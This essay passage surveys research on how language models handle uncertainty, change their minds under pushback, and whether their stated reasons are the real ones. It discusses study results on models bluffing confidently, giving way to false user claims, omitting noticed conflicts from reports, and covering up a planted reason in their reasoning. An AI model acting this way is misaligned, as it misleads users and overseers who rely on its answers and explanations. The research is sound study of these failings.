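Those two models had learned from written examples of reasoning, so they don't show directly what a reward for correct answers does. Tülu 3 gives better evidence because researchers can test it after each stage of training. Its abstention got worse in the stage that rewarded correct answers, as the guessing argument would predict. But on questions with missing details, abstention had already fallen sharply when the model learned from examples of good answers, perhaps because few of those examples had missing details.

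The reasoning models often wrote doubts in their chain of thought but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem can be solved, but their answers don't disclose it. If so, these models resemble the shop assistant trained to please customers.

A small Llama model was used to identify which responses counted as abstentions, and it was right 88% of the time on a sample that people had labelled. The tests can therefore detect large differences, but small ones are not reliable.

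Questions with false premises are particularly hard because the mistake is built into the question. If a user asks when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, a model that looks for a year has already gone wrong, because he won only one prize. Kunda's work suggests that people are similarly vulnerable. In AbstentionBench, false premises remained difficult even for Qwen 2.5 32B, one of the two best models on average. In two of the sets, o1 challenged false premises more often than GPT-4o, but it was not better at abstaining overall, so skill at one kind of abstention doesn't guarantee skill at another.

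A question about something that doesn't exist also has a false premise. Here, guessing for marks can't be the whole explanation for a wrong answer, because no guess could be right. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models behave much the same on nonexistent concepts as on rare real ones, which they are also likely to invent things about. A model may therefore treat a nonexistent disease as a real one that it knows little about. If it has learned from tests to guess about rare diseases, it will guess about nonexistent ones too.

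### Fourteen models and 3,000 questions

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (September 2026), Şenol, Bernard and Liu tested newer models on this kind of question. They wrote 3,000 questions in four equal groups, which asked about invented people, places and ideas; events after the models' training; real but very obscure facts; and documents in which they had blacked out the one detail that mattered. They ran the questions in August 2026 with web search and step-by-step reasoning switched off, and after each answer they asked the model how confident it was.

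They scored 14 models on how often each declined or hedged, how often it avoided a flat false statement, and how closely its confidence matched its accuracy when it gave a definite answer. These are seven of the results:

| Model | Declined or hedged | Avoided a flat falsehood | Calibration (1 is perfect) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 84% | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 89% | 0.58 | 0.80 |
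| Claude 3 Haiku | 86% | 89% | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 68% | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 50% | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 37% | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 35% | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Models that declined more often were not reliably better calibrated. GPT-5.4-mini answered almost every question and was usually wrong, but its stated confidence was a better guide to whether an answer was right than most other models' confidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined more than any other model, but its confidence in the answers it gave was only a middling guide. A user who can check answers might prefer a model like GPT-5.4-mini, because its confidence helps her decide which ones to check, while a user who can't would be safer with one like Claude Haiku 4.5.

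The models could read the documents, so poor reading doesn't explain the low scores. When Şenol and colleagues put the missing details back into 259 of the documents, the models answered 99.2% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.4-mini got all 259 right but ranked only twelfth of the 14 models overall. The models also weren't simply refusing everything, since in 95.8% of the pairs, a model held back when the detail was missing and gave it when it was there.

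The other three groups of questions have no such check. A model could score well on invented institutes by doubting every institute it had rarely read about, including real ones. This may partly explain why Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, finished fourth, far ahead of DeepSeek V4.

The scoring formula encourages this kind of caution. Leaving calibration aside, a model earns 0.75 for declining or hedging on a question, 0.45 for a correct answer without a hedge, and 0 for a flat falsehood. It therefore scores higher by withholding a correct answer than by giving it. That matters little in a test made up mostly of questions the models can't answer, but training a model on this score would reward it for withholding answers.

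The automatic program that sorted the responses also missed many hedges. On a sample of 560 responses that people had labelled, its estimate of how often models held back was about 14 percentage points too low, though the error was smaller for the Claude models than for the rest. The same four Claude models still ranked in the top four under the human labels, so their lead looks real, but its size is uncertain.

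### Doubts that never reach the user

Many people now use models as agents, which search the web and run code over many steps before they report back. An agent may find that its sources conflict with each other or with the model's initial beliefs. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether agents notice such conflicts and report them to the user.

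The study tested five agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands with GPT-5, Qwen-Agent with two sizes of Qwen3.5, and a small system from Nvidia. In one part, the agents received two passages that contradicted each other. The four agents with results for this part answered correctly 3% to 7% of the time, compared with 39% to 65% when both passages were correct.

In the other part, the agents worked on long research tasks. The researchers chose questions that the model had answered wrongly from memory and then stood by when asked again, so a successful search would contradict its original answer. They scored whether the agent recognized a conflict while working, whether it then took a further step to resolve the conflict, and how often it admitted any doubt when its final answer was wrong.

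On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, Claude Code was the most accurate agent, at 55%. It also scored 90 out of 100 for recognizing conflicts, on a measure that penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms. Yet none of its roughly fifty wrong final answers on BrowseComp admitted uncertainty. Across all the agents and tasks, higher accuracy tended to go with fewer admissions of uncertainty. Like Kalai, Sun and colleagues suggest that this happens because tests count an admission of doubt as wrong, while a confident guess may be right.

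They then added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name any unresolved conflict. On MoNaCo, a set of questions that require combining many documents, the instruction had these effects:

| Agent | Wrong answers that admitted doubt, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (GPT-5) | 1.6% → 60.7% | 30.1% → 23.2% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 13.9% → 60.8% | 8.3% → 3.7% |
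| Qwen-Agent (Qwen3.5-9B) | 16.7% → 44.9% | 26.9% → 25.9% |

These models clearly could express doubt when asked. But the measure counts admissions only in wrong answers, so an agent that added the same warning to every answer would get a perfect score without helping the user see which answers to doubt. To show that the instruction made agents more discerning, the researchers would also have to report how often right answers came with a warning. Some of the accuracy loss may come from the marking, which can count an answer as wrong if it offers two possibilities. Accuracy hardly changed, however, for Claude Code on BrowseComp, and it rose for three of the five agents on a third set of tasks.

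### Forecasts, which events mark

Forecasting questions avoid several of these problems. The training text cannot contain the answer, the score does not depend on whether a rater likes the forecast, and the Brier score gives partial credit for honest doubt. Once the outcome is known, people and models can be scored on the same scale.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing contest of this kind. In October 2025, it reported that leading models had already passed the typical member of the public, but superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, were still ahead of every model. After adjusting for question difficulty, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Ignoring the adjustment, that gap is equivalent to about two percentage points of confidence. A perfectly calibrated forecaster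 who was always 91% sure would score about 0.08, and one who was always 89% sure would score about 0.10.

The institute's trend line projected that models would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026, give or take about a year. Models have improved a great deal since that report, so the human lead may now be smaller or gone. Even by late 2025, a system with no stake in the outcome had come close to the best human forecasters. Some of that skill may come from human bettors, though, because a model can score well on questions with betting markets by staying near the market price.

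### Whether different marks would cure bluffing

A consultant may bluff to protect her reputation, because saying "I don't know" could lose her the client. A model has no reputation to protect, but tests have rewarded developers for building models that bluff. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam. They write that models "are always in 'test-taking' mode," whereas students also learn outside the exam room, where they can be embarrassed by making a false claim.

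People often bluff less when the incentives change. Paying survey respondents for "don't know" answers removed most of the partisan gap on factual questions, and some school exams deduct marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing. But much human overconfidence is sincere, and rewarding accuracy can't make people admit doubts they don't have. Other remedies work better for sincere overconfidence. In a 1980 experiment, people became better calibrated when they wrote down reasons why their answer might be wrong. Weather forecasters are unusually well calibrated, probably because they learn the next day whether they were right.

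Models also seem to have both faults. An agent that notes a conflict but leaves it out of its report is failing to express a doubt, and better marking might well correct that. Marking alone would do less for a model that can't tell an invented disease from a rare one, because the model would first have to learn some sign that separates them.

To remedy this, Kalai and his co-authors propose stating the penalty in the question itself. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their argument that Nature published in May 2026, calls this an "open rubric" and recommends adding it to the tests that companies already compete on. An open rubric would also show whether a model adjusts to the stakes. If the rule is to answer only when more than 75% sure, a model that follows it should get more than three-quarters of its answers right, and it should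 answer fewer questions when the threshold rises to 90%.

It is still uncertain whether models trained under such rules would keep the habit in ordinary conversation. Instructions alone have had some success. In AbstentionBench, a prompt describing when to abstain made models abstain more, without much increase in needless abstention. Some researchers have also built the Brier score into the training reward. Training with any such reward has to include plenty of questions the model can answer, or the model will learn to stay silent instead of guessing.

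The penalty for errors also has to come from someone who knows the answers. It can make a model more careful about things that can be checked, such as birthdays, sums and last month's forecasts. But when a model is judged only by the user's approval, as with advice on her business plan, she may prefer an adviser who sounds sure.

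## Measurements of how models change their minds

A language model that sounds sure of an answer may still back down when a user objects. It should do so for a good argument, but not because the user repeats an opinion. To study how models change their minds, researchers have tracked a model's confidence while it reasons alone and challenged its answers to see when it abandons them.

### Why a rational change of belief is hard to predict

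Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80% chance that a new bridge will open on time, and she is about to read an inspector's report. If she knew the report would leave her 90% sure, she should be 90% sure now. So if she is 80% sure, any chance that the report will make her more confident must be balanced by a chance that it will make her less confident.

Say inspectors write favourable reports on 75% of the bridges that will open on time and 25% of those that won't. Her chance of reading a favourable report is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 65%, and it would raise her belief to 0.6 / 0.65, or about 92%. An unfavourable report would lower it to 0.2 / 0.35, or about 57%. Weighted by their chances, the two possible beliefs average out to where she started:

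0.65 × 0.923 + 0.35 × 0.571 = 0.80

A rational reasoner may think a new report will probably make her more confident, but that a bad report would lower her belief nearly twice as far as a good one would raise it. Whatever she believes now, the average change she should expect is zero, which mathematicians call the martingale property. A partisan breaks this rule if she reads a mixed batch of studies every week and always ends the week surer of her side.

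He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the rule into a test. They compare a model's beliefs before and after reasoning on many questions, and fit a straight line:

change in belief = M × prior belief + constant

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score. Three questions are enough to show how it works:

| Prior belief | Belief after reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
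| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | +0.06 |

To get the slope, multiply each prior's distance from the average prior by the matching change's distance from the average change, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the squared distances of the priors:

M = [(−0.3 × −0.06) + 0 + (0.3 × 0.06)] / (0.09 + 0 + 0.09) = 0.036 / 0.18 = 0.2

Each belief moved away from 0.5 by a fifth of its distance from that midpoint. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment, a systematic drift toward the view already held, whatever the evidence. A negative score would mean that beliefs tended to move back from the first impression. The score does not detect every irrational change. A model that raised every belief by 0.05 would break the rule and still score zero, because the constant absorbs a uniform shift.

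### Reasoning that strengthens a first impression

He et al. tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question. Some asked for forecasts of events after the models' training. Others came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions. The rest asked whether a conference should accept a research paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves, with no special instruction, an instruction to question their first view, or an instruction to argue only for it.

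With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The published averages are 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. The average for paper decisions seems to have been calculated without the scores' minus signs. Including them gives about 0.057.

These small numbers measure the drift in a single step of reasoning. If the drift were centred on 50% and continued at the same rate for ten steps, forecasts of 40% and 60% would end up near 36% and 64%. On r/ChangeMyView, beliefs that started at 40% and 60% would end up near 23% and 77%.

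Telling the models to question their first view barely changed their average score, much as reminders to be neutral failed with Spamann's law students. Debate worked better for forecasts, where none of the 18 scores differed detectably from zero. But on paper decisions, GPT-4o scored 0.073 when reasoning alone and 0.189 when debating a copy of itself. DeepSeek R1 was less prone to entrenchment than the other models. It is also the one best known for being trained on correct answers, but we can't tell from one model whether the training was the reason.

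Setups with larger scores also produced worse forecasts. Those with scores near zero had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, which a forecaster gets by always answering 50%, while those with scores around 0.04 did worse than that. The researchers found no such link for paper decisions, which they attribute to noise in conferences' choices.

The link to accuracy matters because a positive slope can have a harmless cause. A model's first answers may be underconfident, for example if it gives a 70% chance to events that happen 90% of the time. Good reasoning should then push those answers further in the same direction. That would have improved the forecasts, so underconfidence probably doesn't explain most of the drift. However, these models were barely better than guessing, and more confidence in poor guesses is bound to make forecasts less accurate. The same drift might do less harm in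 a model whose first answers are more accurate.

### Whose beliefs the score measures

A model's reasoning seldom includes a probability at every step, so the researchers had GPT-4o read the text and estimate the probabilities. Its ratings correlated well with those of three other models (0.75 to 0.78) and two people (0.88 and 0.72), though each person rated only about 20 problems.

GPT-4o had to give its own probability, as an outside observer, after each step, and the starting belief was also GPT-4o's. The score may therefore reflect how the text moves a reader more than how it tracks the confidence of the model that wrote it. A lawyer's speech can make a jury steadily surer of a verdict while the lawyer's private opinion stays the same. Agreement among the raters doesn't remove this problem, because they all did the same task.

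Consistent with this worry, three of the six models got negative scores on paper decisions when told to argue only for their existing belief, even though that instruction should have increased entrenchment. This could happen if GPT-4o expected a paper to be rejected and then read a one-sided case for accepting it, since its belief would move away from where it started.

The score is still useful to anyone who reads a model's reasoning before making a decision, because text that regularly strengthens readers' first impressions can mislead them, whatever goes on inside the model.

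### Holding on to an answer and overreacting to criticism

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, so they did not need a rater.

The main subject was Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. It had to choose between two latitudes for a city, for example 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. It was then given the choice of another model, which was fictitious and had a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and could change its own answer. In half of the conditions, the prompt included Gemma's original answer, and in the rest "xx" replaced it. This comparison works only with a machine, because an experimenter can't make a person forget an answer she just gave.

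Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see its original answer and 13.1% of the time when it could. When the advice disagreed with its answer, it changed 85.0% of the time if it couldn't see the original and 39.2% if it could. Seeing its earlier answer without any advice made Gemma about 21 percentage points more confident than it should have been, even though it had no new information.

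Kumaran and colleagues checked whether Gemma was just copying the displayed answer. They gave it an easy task, picking the even number from a pair, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when it was wrong and 8.8% when it was right, so it was clearly still using the question. In another test, the prompt attributed the displayed answer to a different model of similar size. The bias disappeared, and Gemma changed the answer about as often whether it was visible or not.

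This is backwards, because another model's answer is new information, while Gemma's own answer only repeats information the model already has. The researchers suggest that the model treats its earlier choice as a sign that evidence supported it, as a person might trust a note in her own handwriting after forgetting why she wrote it.

Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% sure of an answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other one. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

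(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

so it should keep its answer. But when its answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, on average. In this example, a drop of that size would leave it 37% sure, and it would switch. Agreeing advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far as it should have. Gemma usually gave in even to an adviser described as right half the time, no better than a coin toss, unless it had been at least 77% sure.

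GPT-4o showed both faults. OpenAI's o1-preview also held on to its own answers, but the researchers couldn't test it for the overreaction because they couldn't read its confidence. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Zhuang (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, also found that models favour their own past choices, more strongly when the prompt suggests they are in control. Larger models may be less prone to this bias.

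### Repeated challenges to newer models

The simplest way to test whether a model changes its answer under pushback is to ask "Are you sure?" *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, an early experiment, found that ten models changed 46% of their answers after this question alone. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed only 4% to 11% of their answers after the question, and 15% to 34% after a false counterclaim. The two experiments used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't give a precise measure of progress.

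How readily a model gives way depends heavily on the question. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight recent models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. After each model answered, a scripted user pushed a different answer three times, with growing insistence. On questions with a known answer, the user was always wrong. By the end, the models had adopted the user's answer this often:

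| Kind of question | Adopted the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Established facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Quantities that nobody knows | 8.0% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Logic puzzles where 4 to 16 clues are needed | 29.7% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

The puzzles give the clearest comparison, because the easy and hard questions came in pairs that shared the same clues. If a user insists that the Dane owns the dog, for instance, an easy question needs only one clue to rule this out, while a hard one may require the model to combine a dozen. Yang and colleagues also checked whether each model could solve a puzzle without pressure from a user. On the hard puzzles, models gave in 35.5% of the time when they couldn't find the answer, but only 3.5% when they could. So when a model gave in, it usually didn't know the answer. When the researchers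 let Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna reason at full length, neither gave in on any hard puzzle.

The 77% for personal choices is harder to interpret because these questions have no correct answer. Agreeing with the user may be reasonable, or it may be the same habit that leads models to take a user's side in a quarrel.

The scripted user pushed back only three times and offered little new argument. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a stubborn user who read each reply and responded with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. Each conversation opened with a question that assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect waiting cars by weight. The table shows how many of the 100 conversations ended with the tested model asserting the falsehood, including the few in which it failed to correct the mistake at the start.

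| Model | Failed to correct it at the start | Gave way by turn 5 | Gave way by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |

These rates may be somewhat too high. Claude Sonnet 5 judged every reply, and a conversation ended the first time it judged that the model had given way. If it wrongly judged this in just 2% of replies, about 40% of conversations in which the model never gave way would still be counted as failures within 25 turns. Tang and colleagues used a strict definition to limit such errors, which could hardly explain Gemini's 93% by turn 10. So the firmness that Yang and colleagues measured on familiar facts doesn't extend to long arguments about obscure ones.

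The two studies differ on emotional appeals. Yang and colleagues found that these worked no better than plain repetition, whereas in *SPINE* a model's position weakened in 44.3% of the turns that used them, the highest rate for any tactic. However, the simulated user in *SPINE* chose its own tactics, and it may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

### Firmness and stubbornness

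A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on most of these tests. *FIGS* (2026) makes this criticism of SYCON Bench, the five-round test that Tang and colleagues used as the basis for theirs. The user in SYCON Bench never gives a valid reason to change an answer, so a model that resists only empty pressure gets the same score as one that would also ignore a proof.

A better test also challenges wrong answers, as *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) did with a small Qwen model and a small Llama model. The same kinds of pushback made the models abandon 42% to 43% of their correct answers but fix only 13% to 14% of their wrong ones. At those rates, a model that starts out 70% correct would be about 44% correct after one round of objections.

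### How a model can be both stubborn and pliable

A model tends to build on its first impression when nobody contradicts it, but it often gives in too easily when somebody does. Both habits can exist in one system because the text that the model continues contains both its own earlier answer and the user's objection, which influence it in opposite directions. Which influence is stronger seems to depend on how confident the model was and how easily it can check the claim. Kumaran and colleagues described both influences in a single equation fitted to trivia questions, and the equation also predicted when Gemma would change its mind on arithmetic problems.

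Neither pull has to come from a wish. Training on human approval may have strengthened models' habit of deferring, but *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that a wrong answer placed in the prompt without a speaker changed 91.6% of answers, compared with 51.3% when one named speaker gave it. Psychologists distinguish between following others because they seem to know better and following them to be accepted. When no speaker gives the wrong answer, there is no one whose acceptance the model could seek by agreeing.

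These findings also show that a model can be committed to its past positions within a conversation, although Burns and Tonetto both claim otherwise in different ways. Gemma resisted changing an answer labelled as its own, but this resistance disappeared when the prompt hid the answer or credited it to another model. The commitment lasts only as long as the text that records it, so it can't sustain a long inquiry as a scholar's commitment can. It is also easier to get rid of, because starting a new conversation removes it.

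People also stick to their answers when nothing is at stake. In a 2007 experiment that Kumaran and colleagues describe, people decided which of two ways a field of dots was drifting and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned heavily toward the choice they had just made, though neither their pride nor their income depended on it. One explanation is that committing to a choice saves the effort of keeping every possibility in mind.

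In Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle, people had to discover a rule that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed, and could test other sets of three. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tried only sets that fitted their guess, so they never found out that the rule was "increasing numbers". None of them had a reason to want a particular rule. A model could likewise become entrenched through a one-sided search, even if it has no self to protect.

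Gemma's overreaction to criticism is less like human behavior. People with a confirmation bias give extra weight to evidence that agrees with them, whereas Gemma gave extra weight to advice that disagreed. Kumaran and colleagues therefore conclude that Gemma showed no confirmation bias in this strict sense. However, Gemma was already so confident when it could see its own answer that any extra weight it gave to agreeing advice would have been hard to detect.

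### Seven failures that do not move together

If entrenchment and excessive deference had a common cause, a developer might cure both by training a model to care more about evidence. The fellowship project behind *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* tested whether this kind of general improvement happens. It listed seven ways to fail at seeking truth:

- hiding confusion behind technical detail
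- shaping answers to avoid offence
- repeating common wisdom
- confirmation bias, measured with the Martingale Score
- sycophancy that affects the reasoning itself
- holding beliefs that don't fit together
- writing so vaguely that nothing could prove the answer wrong

The researchers found promising measures for all but the last. They then trained models to improve on one measure and tested them on the others. About half the time, the training didn't help or made the model worse. Training improved the accuracy of forecasts only when it was on forecasting itself. Across different prompts, accuracy at forecasting did not correlate with accuracy at predicting decisions on papers.

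Two kinds of training helped, within limits. One rewarded a model according to its Brier score on forecasting questions. Its probabilities matched events better, and it got better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. It also became less inclined to shape its answers to avoid offence. The other rewarded a model for mentioning the considerations a human writer had raised, without penalizing it for adding more or for reaching a different conclusion. This made the model much better at thinking of relevant points, even in new subjects, but didn't obviously improve its judgement of those points.

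The two seem to complement each other, since one teaches a model to gather considerations and the other teaches it to weigh them. But a model trained on considerations first and forecasts second performed poorly.

The post calls its results preliminary, and many of the models tested are old. The comparison on the first three failures used models from before mid-2024. Poor measurement can also make transfer seem absent, because two noisy scores may look unrelated even when the abilities behind them are linked. The automatic judge's scores for the first three failures correlated only moderately with people's, at about 0.6.

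If the result holds for newer models, it is a reason not to describe any of them as simply open-minded or devoted to truth. A model could make excellent forecasts and still abandon a correct answer when a user insists it is wrong, so a developer would have to test and train these habits separately.

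## Evidence on whether stated reasons are the real ones

If a user asks a chatbot why it changed its answer, the explanation will probably sound sensible, but it may not be the real reason. Psychologists have the same difficulty with people, so they control what influences a choice and then check whether people mention that influence.

### Stockings and swapped faces

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) discusses an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

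Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind such choices. They thought people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as Bem thought people infer their attitudes. Psychologists use the term "confabulation" for a made-up explanation that the speaker believes.

Philosophers still disagree about what the stocking study shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. For instance, a shopper might correctly report that the last pair felt softer and be wrong only about why.

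In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then explain their choice while holding the photograph. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and the researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness". Some people explained their choice by praising a feature that only the rejected face had, so that feature could not have caused the choice.

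*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* cites comparisons of the reasons people gave for swapped faces with the reasons they gave for faces they had actually chosen. These found no significant difference in features such as certainty, detail or emotion. A confident, specific explanation is therefore weak evidence that people know why they made a choice.

People who rate AI answers can also defend a choice they didn't make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two answers and then showed them the rejected one as their choice. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One person who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer was a planet. Developers don't normally swap answers, so this doesn't show that the ratings they collect are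 wrong, but it is a reason to be careful with raters' explanations.

### Whether inventing a reason takes a stake

People in these experiments may have noticed more than they said. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version with colour photographs and 41 participants, who reported 56% of the swaps at the time. The researchers then told the participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs. They identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps, a common sign of surprise.

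Ten people never mentioned a swap during the task. Nine of them later said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. So some apparent confabulation comes from people who notice a swap and go along with it. People seem to miss swaps more often with faces, which are harder to remember. In a second experiment with faces, people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported.

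People gave these explanations without needing a stake in the choice. They gained nothing if the stockings on the right were better, or if one stranger's face was more attractive than another's. They may have wanted to look sensible or avoid accusing the experimenter of a mistake, but those wishes would lead them to defend whichever option they were given.

A stake might even make people notice more. Grassi and colleagues told about half of the first group that correct choices would improve their chances in a raffle for 50-euro coupons. The raffle made no detectable difference, though both halves were already highly motivated. Grassi and colleagues also cite studies in which children noticed about 85% of swaps between familiar chocolate brands, and adults noticed almost every false answer about their own misconduct. But people also remember familiar things better, so these results don't isolate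 the effect of caring. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found no such effect.

### Slipping a model the answer

Researchers can test a language model in much the same way. They ask it a multiple-choice question, and it answers A. In a fresh conversation, they ask again but add a hint, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C." If the model now answers C, the hint probably changed its answer. They then check whether its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, admits this:

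faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning admits using the hint / all answers changed by the hint

The best-known figures for how often reasoning models disclose using a hint in the prompt come from Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports them as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Training on correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off.

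Young ran a similar test on 12 open models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The models admitted it in 69.7% of those cases overall, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also depended on the hint:

| What the hint said | Reasoning admitted using it |
|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% |
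| A professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

Models were least likely to say they had relied on an answer when it was presented as their own earlier one, which is notable because Gemma also stuck with answers labelled as its own. The models may have mentioned a stolen answer key more often because it is unusual in an exam question.

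These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his definition of an admission was broader. Even within his study, Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint, but 98.9% under a method that first searched for telltale phrases. The two methods can disagree because a model can mention the professor and still claim to have worked out the answer by itself.

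Some answers may also have changed by chance, in which case there was no influence from the hint to report. Young asked each question only once without a hint, though he used settings that minimize variation in a model's answers.

### Noticed but not mentioned

Many chatbots show users only the final answer or make the longer reasoning less visible. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, therefore searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words related to each hint. When a model gave the hinted wrong answer, such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%.

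This resembles the behavior of people who noticed a swap but explained the wrong picture anyway. However, the keyword search is crude because it counted ordinary words such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which the model may have used for other purposes in thousands of words of reasoning. The prompt also asked the model to select one answer, so a short reply might leave out the hint because it gives few reasons at all.

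Reasoning can also be unfaithful without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and justify it differently each time. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. At least one argument must be wrong, and a tendency to say "yes" may explain both answers better than the model's stated reasons do.

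A model's reasoning sometimes doesn't support its conclusion. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a model called Gemma 27B reasoned about whether to recommend honesty or deception, and another model tried to predict its recommendation from the reasoning alone. The predictions were right for about 97% of the honest recommendations but only 53% of the deceptive ones. Half of the recommendations in the sample were deceptive, so a prediction of deception would have been right about 95% of the time (53 correct predictions for every 3 incorrect ones). The paper's description of the 53% figure as no better than chance is therefore a little misleading. About half of the deceptive recommendations could be recognized from the reasoning, while the rest followed reasoning that seemed to lead to honesty.

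### Asking the model why

The closest parallel to the swapped faces is an experiment in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers planted a reason in a model's own reasoning. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Normally, more than 99% of the lists included the expected name, in this case Einstein. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the reasoning that gave either a hateful or a fairly mild reason to leave him out, and afterwards asked why he was missing.

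| Model | Name still listed: hateful reason | Name still listed: mild reason | Planted reason admitted: hateful | Planted reason admitted: mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 44% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 7% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 14% | 1% | 14% |

The models often gave a respectable reason, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields, instead of the planted one. Qwen3-235B usually reported the mild reason, so it could report what was in its reasoning. Its silence about the hateful reason therefore looks more like covering up than failing to notice. Training on human approval could produce this, since raters would be unlikely to reward a model for saying that it hates humans.

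The admission rates may be somewhat too low. One part of the paper describes asking the question only when the name was missing, but another describes asking it in all 30,000 cases. If the researchers always asked, they sometimes asked DeepSeek-R1 why it had left out a name that was on its list.

The experiment also shows that what a model writes while reasoning can change its conclusion. Planting one sentence removed the expected name from most lists.

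A model can explain a choice it had not made until someone asked about it. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told a model to choose secretly among ten options. Unlike a person, who would have picked one in her head, the model had not yet made a particular choice, because every run had the same text up to that point and left the model in the same state. When the researchers asked for the choice, the answers were spread across the ten options, and the model's explanation fitted whichever one it had named. When the text already contained a secret choice and a reason for it, the model gave that reason.

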